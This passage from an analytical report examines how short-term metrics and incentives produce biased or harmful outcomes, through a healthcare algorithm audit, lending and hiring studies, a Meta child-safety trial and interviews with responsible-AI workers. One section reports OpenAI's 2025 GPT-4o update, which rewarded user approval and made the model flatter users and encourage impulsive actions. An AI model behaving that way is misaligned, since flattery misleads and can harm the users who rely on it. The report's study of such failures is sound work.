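Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide whom to invite. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The product used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not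 her race, to predict her medical costs in the next.

The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. If the scores reflected medical need equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally sick on average:

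$$E[\,H \mid R,\ \text{Black}\,] = E[\,H \mid R,\ \text{White}\,],$$

where R is the score and H is a measure of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses. In fact, at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

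The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. If two patients each have four chronic illnesses, but one costs $9,000 a year and the other $7,200, an algorithm that forecasts both costs perfectly will still rank the second patient lower. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why Black patients received less care, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of them.

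To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
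|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that switched from predicting total cost to predicting illness, a fairer target, would miss some of its most expensive patients. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and a hospital that wants to reduce avoidable costs would still find nearly as much of them (18.2% instead of 18.7%). Predicting avoidable cost directly would find more of it than predicting total cost does, and would also select more Black patients.

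The paper's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation behind it replaces healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin are equally sick. This requires data on patients' actual health, which isn't available when an algorithm makes its predictions, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

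Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. A company that relies on human review to catch unfair scores should check whether reviewers actually change the outcome.

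After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past data and did not change who received care. They planned to include such improvements in a later version.

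This audit is strong evidence of harm because the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its target and the patients' later health, and took no money from the manufacturer. It is much weaker evidence about the manufacturer's motives. The manufacturer cooperated, which fits the theory that neglect is often a mistake that better information can correct, but it did so only after outsiders with unusually good data had found the problem. The industry also gave manufacturers little reason to look for such problems. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, so a manufacturer that switched to predicting health would probably have ranked lower.

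A longer time horizon wouldn't have helped either. If Black patients continue to receive less care for the same illnesses, an algorithm that predicts costs over ten years will have much the same bias as one that predicts them over one year.

### A lender that judged its staff on short-term results

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence on short-term metrics. It used records from a company in the United Kingdom where human examiners decided who got high-cost loans. The company wanted long-run profit but evaluated its examiners on a short-run measure.

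The test for bias depends on the last few applicants whom examiners accept from each group. If examiners hold everyone to the same standard, these marginal applicants should be equally profitable. The company assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are stricter than others. Suppose a strict examiner approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and a lenient one approves 600 of a similar 1,000. If the lenient examiner's loans earn £10,000 more in total, the extra 100 loans earned an average of £100 each. If the same calculation for immigrants gives £300, the company has been turning away immigrants who would have been more profitable than the other applicants it accepted. (These figures are invented.)

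Dobbie and colleagues found significant bias against immigrant and older applicants when they measured long-run profit, but no evidence of bias when they used the short-run measure. They conclude that the bias arose because the company wanted long-run profit but rewarded examiners for short-run results. In their model, examiners who pursue a short-term outcome turn away applicants who are short of cash, who may look worse at first but be profitable over a longer period.

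This is some of the best evidence that a short-term metric can cause unequal treatment, because the metric and the bias come from the same real company. It also shows how an internal audit could miss the bias. A manager who checked the decisions against the measure used to evaluate the examiners would have found nothing wrong, just as a check of the health algorithm against costs would have found nothing wrong.

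The finding is limited to one lender and human examiners. Bias here means that the company gave up profit on a group, which isn't the same as harm to that group. The model of Liu and colleagues shows that extra loans can leave people worse off, which is a particular concern with high-cost loans.

According to Dobbie and colleagues, a decision rule that used machine learning to predict long-run profit could raise profits and eliminate the bias. The company was neglecting its own interests as well as those of some applicants, so a better metric could help both. It would not help applicants who are unprofitable in both the short and the long run.

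### Hiring people from unfamiliar groups

An employer has a selective labels problem similar to a lender's, because it learns little about applicants it never interviews. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies what happens when an algorithm for screening CVs places some value on learning about such applicants.

An ordinary algorithm ranks applicants by their estimated chance of success, based on people the company chose in the past. An exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a company has interviewed 1,000 people from one group and hired 100, and interviewed 25 from another and hired 2. The estimated hiring rates are 10% and 8%. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is about 0.9 percentage points for the first group and 5.4 for the second. An ordinary algorithm ranks the first group higher. An algorithm that adds one standard error to each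 estimate scores the groups at 10.9% and 13.4%, so it selects more people from the second for interviews.

The bonus shrinks as the company learns. If the second group's hiring rate is still 8% after 400 interviews, its score falls to about 9.4% and the algorithm goes back to favouring the first group. If the rate turns out to be 12%, the company has found good candidates whom the ordinary algorithm would have kept rejecting. Unlike a quota, the bonus depends only on how little experience the company has of similar applicants, not on anyone's race or gender as such.

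Li and colleagues tested the approach on a Fortune 500 company's recruitment records for professional services jobs. Compared with the company's existing practices, the exploring algorithm chose interview candidates who were more likely to be hired, and it also increased diversity. The algorithm that learned only from past choices also improved hiring rates, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

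A recruiting team that looked only at the hiring rate would therefore count both algorithms as improvements and might miss the difference between them. The case resembles that of the hypothetical lender, whose new model raises profit but reduces approvals for group Y. In the recruiting data, however, the company could improve its metric without a similar loss.

The comparison estimates what the algorithms would have done with past applicants, so it doesn't show how recruiters would respond to the exploring algorithm's suggestions. It also measures a candidate's quality by whether the company eventually hired her. If interviewers are biased against a group, its members will look weaker than they are, and the exploring algorithm will learn that bias.

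Exploration also has an immediate drawback, because some of the unfamiliar candidates will be weak. But an unsuccessful interview may take only a few hours, so exploration is easier to justify in recruiting than in lending.

### Field evidence for feedback loops

None of these studies follows a complete feedback loop, which would require observing a decision, its effect on people or data, a new model trained on the changed data, and that model's later decisions. Such direct evidence is very scarce for fairness outcomes. The policing loops in the earlier models, for example, appeared in simulations.

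The health-care algorithm shows why the evidence takes so long to collect. The algorithm uses claims from 2013 to score patients for 2014, when the hospital decides whom to help. Any effect of that help appears in the claims for 2014 and 2015. If the manufacturer trained a new model in 2016, the hospital could use it to choose patients in 2017. Even on this fast schedule, one round takes four years. The researchers would also need to know which version of the model scored each patient, and they would need a comparison group because changes in insurance, medicine or the hospital could affect the later data.

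It isn't clear whether this loop would keep a sick patient's score too low or eventually correct it. If she gets no extra help, she might continue to see doctors rarely, so her costs and her next score would stay low. Or her health might deteriorate until she needs emergency care, which would raise her costs and her score and get her into the programme, but only after she had become seriously ill. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks that ruled out a large effect of the programme on patients' health within the same year. These checks made their audit more reliable, but they also suggest that finding a loop through patients' health would require several years of data.

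Recent research has improved the methods more than the field evidence. *FairSense* (2025) provides another way to simulate how a system's fairness changes over time, but its simulations have not yet been validated against real outcomes. Li and colleagues extended their hiring study by simulating changes over time in the potential of real applicants, and found that exploring algorithms learned better under these changes.

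The lack of field evidence leaves it uncertain whether such loops are rare. Companies have the records needed to look for them, including old model versions and the decisions based on each one, but outsiders usually don't. To make a study possible, a lender could start by keeping those records for five years and not rejecting anyone based on a score it couldn't later reproduce.

### A wrongful arrest

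A wrongful arrest in Detroit is a well-documented example of a rare harm. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft of watches from a shop that he hadn't committed. Face recognition software had matched a blurred image from the shop's security video to a photo from his old driving licence. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

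A few months before the arrest, Obermeyer and colleagues had already cited research showing that face recognition systems of the kind police use were worse at recognising women and Black people. A high accuracy figure can also hide the error that led to this arrest. If every photo in a test shows somebody who is in the database, the test measures how often the software finds the right person, but not whom it suggests when the right person is missing from the database.

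The number of comparisons matters as well. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A test with 100,000 pairs of photos would probably find no errors. But a search through 10 million photos would produce about ten false matches, and if the error rate is five times as high for one group, a search within a database of that group's faces would produce about fifty. Poor image quality could make this worse. (These rates are invented, but the multiplication applies to any large database.)

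Testing the software alone would also leave out what the police do with a match. Detectives can treat it as a lead to investigate or as nearly conclusive, and how much harm a false match does depends largely on which they do. The company that sells the software may learn of a wrongful arrest only if the arrested person sues or speaks to a journalist. Its customer is the police department, so the arrest needn't reduce sales or use.

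### Instagram's break reminder

Audits and individual cases seldom reveal what managers knew or why they acted as they did. Lawsuits can, because courts can compel companies to hand over documents and employees to testify. In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to trial in Oakland, California. They accused it of designing its products to hook children and of misleading the public about the risks, which Meta denied. The case concerned child safety rather than unequal treatment of groups, but it provides evidence of how product metrics can affect a decision about a possible harm.

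Much of the testimony was about Take a Break, an Instagram feature that prompts users to pause after scrolling for a set time. When Instagram launched it in December 2021, users had to turn it on themselves. George Volichenko, who joined the company's teen wellbeing team in 2022, testified that only two or three of every 1,000 regular teenage users used it, according to MLex (2026). The team wanted the reminder on by default. It thought leaders would never agree to this for all teenagers, so it proposed the change only for new 13-year-old users, but leaders rejected the proposal.

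*Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Volichenko's explanation that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." These metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products. According to MLex, he also described a fear that the metrics would fall sharply and that several levels of management would have to explain why.

This is close to what the multitask model predicts. A manager who approved the reminder would have to answer for any drop in use, but might get no credit if some 13-year-olds slept better. The team had also shrunk its proposal before presenting it, so a record of rejected proposals would understate how much the metrics influenced its work. However, Volichenko described a fear, not an experimental result. A month-long A/B test on new 13-year-old users could have measured any loss in time spent, though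 it might have revealed little about their health.

The company's public figures gave a very different impression of the reminder feature. When Instagram launched it, its head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. If 3 in 1,000 teenagers turn on a reminder and 90% of them keep it, fewer than 3 in 1,000 are using it. The 90% figure can be correct and still be almost useless as a measure of how many teenagers the feature protects, because it counts only those who turned it on.

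Volichenko, who left Meta in early 2023, also testified that his manager had told him not to worry about low adoption, since the team existed partly to protect the company in future lawsuits. If his account is accurate, this is an example of decoupling, because Meta had a policy of protecting teenagers and a team to carry it out but didn't give the team enough authority to make much difference.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that performance reviews and pay for people who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on the number of users and how long they stayed (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said. He added that there were no goals or metrics for checking the ages of users who seemed to be under 13. He compared a break reminder that users must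 turn on to an airbag that drivers must switch on for every journey.

Béjar also testified that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could make major changes within months if he prioritized them. This suggests that senior managers could have overridden the metrics. If so, the metrics explain why lower-level employees struggled to get safety work approved, but not why senior managers left those metrics in place.

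### Meta's defence

Meta's lawyers argued that the company had taken the risks to teenagers seriously, tried to reduce them and not deceived anyone. Mosseri told the court that most teenagers didn't want Take a Break and that Instagram had gone ahead with it anyway, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). He acknowledged that the share using it had been a low single-digit percentage before it became the default. That is higher than Volichenko's figure, possibly because the two were counting different things. Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled by waiting until September 2024, nearly three years after the launch, to turn the feature on by default for teenagers. He also objected to judging the company by one feature when it had introduced many.

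The low uptake partly supports both sides. Teenagers may have had no interest in the reminder, as Mosseri suggested. But people often leave settings as they find them, and Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that the company knew fewer people would use the feature if it was off by default. Low use of an optional feature is therefore poor evidence that users would reject it as a default. A default reminder might still have done little, since users could dismiss it with one tap.

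Meta's cross-examination exposed limits in the testimony against it. Béjar conceded that the company employed hundreds of people on safety and that he considered some of them well qualified. In his second period at Meta, from 2019 to 2021, he was an outside contractor who lacked access to some resources and didn't work directly with Zuckerberg, as Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reports. He had also been a key witness against the company in four trials. Volichenko had worked there as a data scientist and described decisions his superiors had made.

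The two sides also disputed the harm itself. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for the states, said the evidence as a whole established a causal path from social media use to poor mental health. Under questioning, she acknowledged that her conclusions applied to social media in general, not specifically to Facebook or Instagram. One of her charts showed that boys who used no social media were unhappier than boys who used it for up to five hours a day. Meta said its own research had found no clear link between teenagers' social media use and poor wellbeing.

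The Oakland evidence is stronger than the health-care audit on managers' reasons but weaker on the extent of harm. It includes direct testimony about why managers rejected a safety proposal, but the evidence about how much harm the proposal would have prevented is disputed. Lawyers for the states also selected their documents and witnesses from many years of activity at a very large company. They had no reason to present cases in which Meta accepted a fall in use to improve safety, so the trial can't show how often Meta put metrics ahead of safety.

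One document shown to the jury, about regulation, read in part, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Fogu said he couldn't remember whether he had written it. The sentence would fit a company that weighs fines against the benefits of a practice, but one sentence from an internal document, without the discussion around it, is weak evidence of company policy.

### The $17 billion settlement

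The trial ended in its second week. On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and made a separate agreement with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the main settlement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Because the case settled, no court decided whose account of Take a Break was right.

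Several terms directly limit the use that Meta's core metrics reward. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them:

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- Meta must block notifications to them by default at night and during school hours.
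- It can't show them the number of likes or offer them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can choose a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to personalise its content.
- Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content.
- An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

According to CyberInsider, most of the obligations last ten years, but the daily limit and the night-time block initially last five. In 2026, Meta accepted a time limit for all users under 18 that they can't remove themselves, four years after the wellbeing team failed to get approval for a reminder that new 13-year-olds could dismiss with a tap.

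The requirement to answer 90% of reports within six hours is itself a metric, and Meta could meet it with quick replies that don't resolve the problems reported. The auditor will therefore need to check what happens to the reports as well as how fast Meta responds.

Competition helps explain why a company might not adopt such limits on its own. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour, its night-time block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta pays more. Meta's chief legal officer said that the framework would succeed only if all other platforms followed. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the concern is plausible because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open another app.

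It is harder to judge whether the payments will change Meta's behaviour. They are spread over ten years, so even the maximum averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Over the full ten years, that maximum totals only slightly more than the roughly $16 billion net profit Meta reported for its most recent quarter. The required product changes may therefore matter more, depending on how much they reduce use. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims under the settlement.

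### Internal records of gaps between groups

The trial did produce one internal figure about a gap between groups. In a 2023 presentation that Fogu's team prepared for Instagram's leaders, a slide originally showed that teenagers saw 1.5 times as much bullying, hate, nudity, violence and suicide-related content as adults did. Fogu acknowledged that someone had removed the figure from that slide. When Meta's lawyer questioned him, he said it appeared on another slide, according to The Jerusalem Post.

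The states could call the removal concealment, but the leaders still had the information if they saw the same number elsewhere in the presentation. Either way, the figure shows that the company could measure unequal exposure when it chose to, but it doesn't show what caused the gap. Teenagers might follow different accounts or spend more time on the app, or the ranking system might treat them differently, and each cause would call for a different remedy.

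Public records rarely contain all the evidence needed to show that a company rejected a fix for a racial or ethnic disparity to protect a product metric: a measured gap, a proposed fix, a forecast of how much the fix would lower the metric, and a decision. Even where disparities have led to legal action, as with discriminatory ad delivery, a disparity can be proved without showing that anyone rejected a fix for this reason. The strongest evidence that a company put metrics ahead of a warning is therefore about child safety, while the strongest evidence of racial disparity comes from an audit that provides little information about managers' motives. Together, they make it plausible that the proposed mechanism operates in fairness cases, but they don't establish how often.

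Public exposure can also make such records harder to obtain. Mosseri testified that after a former employee leaked internal research in 2021, Instagram moved people who worked on sensitive research about teenagers into a single team and gave fewer employees access to the results. He denied encouraging anyone to hide information. Volichenko said that Meta routinely labelled sensitive messages as confidential legal communications, while Meta's lawyers told the judge that the company had done nothing wrong. Whatever the reasons, restricting access makes engineers on other products less likely to learn about harms that their own work could reduce.

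### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI didn't report whether some groups suffered more than others, so this was not a fairness failure in the usual sense. But it shows how a company can launch a harmful change when its measurements look good, even though some of its experts have doubts.

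OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its answers with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

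The tests before launch mostly favoured release:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague warning. It launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

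The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. The company's A/B tests also measure users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and a test that counts those ratings will show an improvement. Including more users in the test would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem. The hypothetical lender would make the same mistake if it trained a model to maximise short-term profit and then used short-term profit to check whether the model was fair.

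In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy an answer that supports a bad decision and rate it highly long before the consequences appear.

The number of users also made rare harms important. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If sycophantic answers led to serious harm for one user in 100,000 (an invented rate), about 5,000 people would be harmed in a week. A test with 50,000 users would contain half a case on average.

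OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Instagram took nearly three years to make its break reminder the default. One likely reason for the difference in speed is that anybody could see the flattery in a single conversation, whereas the effects of heavy use on teenagers are gradual and disputed. This fits the theory that concern for reputation leads companies to fix visible harms first. Restoring an old model was also technically simple and didn't require OpenAI to give up an established source of growth.

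OpenAI then said that it would change its launch approval process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This last change is the most relevant to product teams because it allows the company to block a release over a concern that it hasn't quantified. It will also sometimes delay a good model because a tester is mistaken, and OpenAI didn't say how it would settle conflicts between testers' judgments and metrics.

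OpenAI wrote this account a week after its own embarrassing failure and had an interest in presenting the problem as an honest mistake, quickly corrected. The account is most credible where it is unflattering, such as the admission that OpenAI went ahead despite its testers' doubts. It is less informative about incentives, and omits who made the decision, whether anyone faced a deadline or a growth target, and how often similar doubts had proved unfounded. Outsiders could judge the new process better if OpenAI published how many launches it had blocked on testers' advice despite favourable A/B results.

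## Interviews and surveys of the people who do the work

Researchers have asked employees of technology companies about deadlines, targets and rewards, usually promising not to name them. In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations whose work included responsible AI, the effort to find and reduce harms from their company's AI systems. Their jobs ranged from engineering and product management to law and human resources.

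Eleven of the 26 interviewees did this work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. One interviewee said that many volunteers couldn't work out how to describe the work in their performance reviews. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to launch. The multitask model predicts that volunteers will do less of this work as the rewards for their official jobs rise, but the interviews didn't test this.

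### Work that performance reviews ignore

Most of the interviewees said that they lacked metrics to capture the effect of their work. Rakova and colleagues list seven related problems:

- Product teams work to short timelines, so they don't consider metrics meant to capture long-term outcomes.
- Time pressure pushes individuals towards short-term goals that are easier to measure.
- Qualitative research gets low priority because engineering teams often lack the skills for it.
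- Senior managers may expect "magic", such as an easy fix that doesn't exist.
- Companies don't measure the qualities of good leadership.
- They don't reward leaders who deal with problems early.
- Performance reviews leave out responsible AI work.

Only the first two problems are about short time horizons. A company that judged its teams every two years instead of every quarter might ease them, but an engineer would still get no credit for fairness work if her performance review didn't cover it.

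Interviewees on product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or churn (the share of customers who leave). Some thought a misleading metric was a bigger threat than no metric. At the hypothetical lender, for example, an engineer could easily report the $54,000 in profit lost by rejecting creditworthy people, but that figure omits the applicants' losses.

Others argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. This is hard to prove in any particular case, as Repenning and Sterman found in factories. Interviewees had more success when they warned of bad publicity. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

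A few interviewees described better practices at their companies, which had adopted ways to evaluate the risks of AI products or rewarded employees for teaching colleagues about those risks. These interviewees were a minority in 2019, but Rakova and colleagues recruited people through personal recommendations, so the proportions are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

### Launch dates, reorganisations and personal risk

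Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, but the schedule made their work difficult. Product managers controlled each project's time and money, and senior managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Fairness teams often saw a model only after engineers had trained it, when a serious problem could delay the launch.

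One interviewee who wasn't an ethics worker, a director the paper calls Siva, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and launch metrics, and ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms. If the launch metrics don't compare groups, a director who relies on them has no reason to notice such a problem. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

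Frequent reorganisations made ethics work harder. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics workers usually can't order a product team to change anything, so they depend heavily on personal relationships, which a reorganisation can break up. A reorganisation could also prevent a company from learning about delayed harm. If the lender planned to check refused applicants' credit records after a year, the engineers who set up the comparison might by then be working on something else.

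Several interviewees felt that raising concerns put their careers at risk. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to discover a problem close to launch and thought he might then have to become a whistle-blower without any protection. Interviewees from marginalised backgrounds said that people like them often felt this pressure more strongly. In the multitask example, fairness work only fails to earn a bonus, but someone in Dave's position could lose a promotion or a job over it.

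People who are unhappy at work may be more willing to give such interviews. On the other hand, many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. The most serious cases may therefore be missing.

### The unequal burden of proof

James interned at a company that made its money from engagement, the time and attention people give to a product. His team studied whether the company should slow down some activity on its platform to prevent harm. He said that to persuade managers, the team needed concrete evidence that doing nothing would lose the company more money than slowing things down. He never saw such evidence while he was there, and the company's data systems weren't designed to produce it. Without it, the company continued to favour changes that increased engagement.

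This is a very demanding standard of proof. Suppose that slowing the spread of certain posts would cost $2 million a year in advertising. Suppose also that doing nothing carries a 10% chance of a $50 million loss from lawsuits and departing advertisers. The expected loss from doing nothing is $5 million, so a company that cares only about profit should slow the posts down. But managers who want to be 95% sure that the change will pay for itself will reject it, because there is a 90% chance that the lawsuits never come. (These figures are invented.)

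If the $50 million loss fell on users who couldn't recover it in court, James's team would not meet the standard even with perfect evidence.

A feature that increases engagement has to meet a lower standard. It has to do well in an A/B test, but nobody has to show that it will do no harm in later years. Holding both kinds of change to James's standard would be a mistake, because no team can be 95% sure that a new feature will never cause serious harm, and the company would launch almost nothing. It would be fairer to compare the expected benefits and drawbacks of both, including uncertain ones.

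The evidence for this unequal burden comes mainly from one former intern's account of three months at one company, but some other testimony is consistent with it. Ali and colleagues report that some product teams assumed any fairness change would make their models less accurate or reduce revenue, although Dave said this didn't happen in practice. Volichenko's account of why Instagram's leaders rejected the default break reminder also fits. Neither example shows how much evidence of harm would have changed the decision.

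Sometimes nobody could tell engineers what standard to meet. When one ethics worker recommended tools that compare a model's performance across groups, engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. The question was reasonable, but often there was no clear answer. A team without one will find it easier to concentrate on the launch date, which is definite.

### Engineers who build recommender systems

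Feedback loops get little attention in most of these interviews. They are more prominent in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews from 2022 with 11 people who build recommender systems at seven large technology companies, each of which served more than a billion customers a year.

These engineers test a model on historical data before releasing it to real users. That test is limited because the data show how people responded to an earlier system's recommendations. If that system showed a star's songs to 100,000 people and a newcomer's to 100, the data reveal very little about how the newcomer would do with a larger audience. One engineer mentioned trying to avoid a loop in which popular items keep getting more exposure. The same engineer described releasing a model and then repeatedly correcting it with data from its new users, and acknowledged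 that this could confirm the model's existing bias.

Engineers were reluctant to try published bias-reduction methods on a live system. One said that a large drop in the model's performance would be a disaster. The company would notice such a drop quickly, but might never notice the unfairness the method was meant to correct.

All 11 participants spent at most 10% of their time on fairness, or four hours of a 40-hour week. Two of them said they had thousands of groups to consider. Software can compare 2,000 groups in seconds, but at the 5% significance level it could produce about 100 false alarms. If each took half an hour to investigate, an engineer with four hours a week would need about three months to check them all.

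Most interviewees were neutral about getting more time for this work, and one said concentrating on "important" metrics made sense for the company. Another thought the harm done by a former employer's platform wasn't bad enough to justify spending half of one's time on it. This may be right, but an engineer who spends a few hours a week looking for harm is not in a good position to judge how bad it is.

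Fairness teams usually got involved after the model had reached users. Most of the engineers said they could decide whether to act on the fairness team's advice. One said their team would normally remove a single feature (one of the model's inputs) if advised to, but anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. Late advice is therefore likely to lead to small repairs, even when the problem lies in the model's basic design.

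The same engineers had a much better opinion of their legal teams, which became involved at the start, when engineers requested data. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one said. This suggests that engineers under pressure from metrics don't simply resent anyone who slows them down, but the interviews can't show whether the legal teams succeeded because of their early involvement, their authority or the clarity of their rules. Their task was also simpler in some ways, because it is easier to decide whether a model may use a person's religion than whether its recommendations are fair. A ban on using such data can also make fairness harder to check. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said they couldn't evaluate certain concerns because they had no data on sensitive characteristics.

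Yan and colleagues interviewed only technical staff, so fairness teams might describe these conflicts differently. Because they held just 11 interviews, the researchers claim that such problems exist, but not that they are common.

### Product managers and their incentives

Ethics workers tend to think product managers decide whether a concern delays a launch. Smith and colleagues asked product managers about generative AI through 25 interviews in the United States and an online survey of 303 people in several countries.

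Many of the interviewed managers didn't think they had the power others attributed to them. They saw themselves as applying standards set by more senior people, and some assumed that another team had already checked for problems. One said he trusted that his colleagues had approved a tool as responsible before it reached him. If engineers leave ethical decisions to product managers, and product managers leave them to executives or a compliance team, a harm can go unexamined even though nobody decided to ignore it.

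One interviewee, whom the paper calls Jae, said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff", and that blocking launches without telling people how to proceed would be a disaster for the company. Others described a conflict between measurable short-term results and the more abstract aim of preventing future harm. These accounts agree with what Ali and colleagues heard from ethics workers, and are more convincing because they come from the people those workers negotiate with.

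In the survey, however, fewer respondents reported a lack of incentives (about 37%) than a lack of resources or tools (46%) or a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like (77%). The 77% may not be reliable, because 27% chose "none" from the same list of problems. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both or the table contains an error.

About 80% of respondents reported at least one responsible practice. The most common was protecting data privacy, at 47%. About 30% had tested for fairness or bias, 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Smith and colleagues conclude that individuals can do some of this work without much support, but that the kinds that take more resources depend on the organisation.

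### What the survey shows about leadership

Respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices in the survey. After adjusting for industry and company size, their odds of reporting a practice (the number who reported it divided by the number who didn't) were 1.94 to 4.42 times those of other respondents.

Smith and colleagues describe these odds ratios as increases in likelihood, which makes the effects sound larger than they are. Suppose that 30% of people without committed leaders test for bias, which is odds of 30/70, or 0.43. For people with committed leaders, the odds would be 4.42 times as high, or 1.89, which means that 65% would test for bias. They would be about twice as likely to test, not more than four times as likely. The largest odds ratio in the study, 14.44, links adversarial testing to having a policy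 on generative AI. Only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done such testing, so this estimate is probably imprecise.

An odds ratio also can't show that commitment from leaders causes employees to act. Suppose that half of 200 respondents work at companies that once lost a discrimination lawsuit. Because of the lawsuit, these companies are more likely to have committed leaders, and their lawyers insist on more testing. In this invented example, the leaders themselves make no difference:

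| Company | Tested for bias, committed leaders | Tested for bias, other leaders |
|---|---|---|
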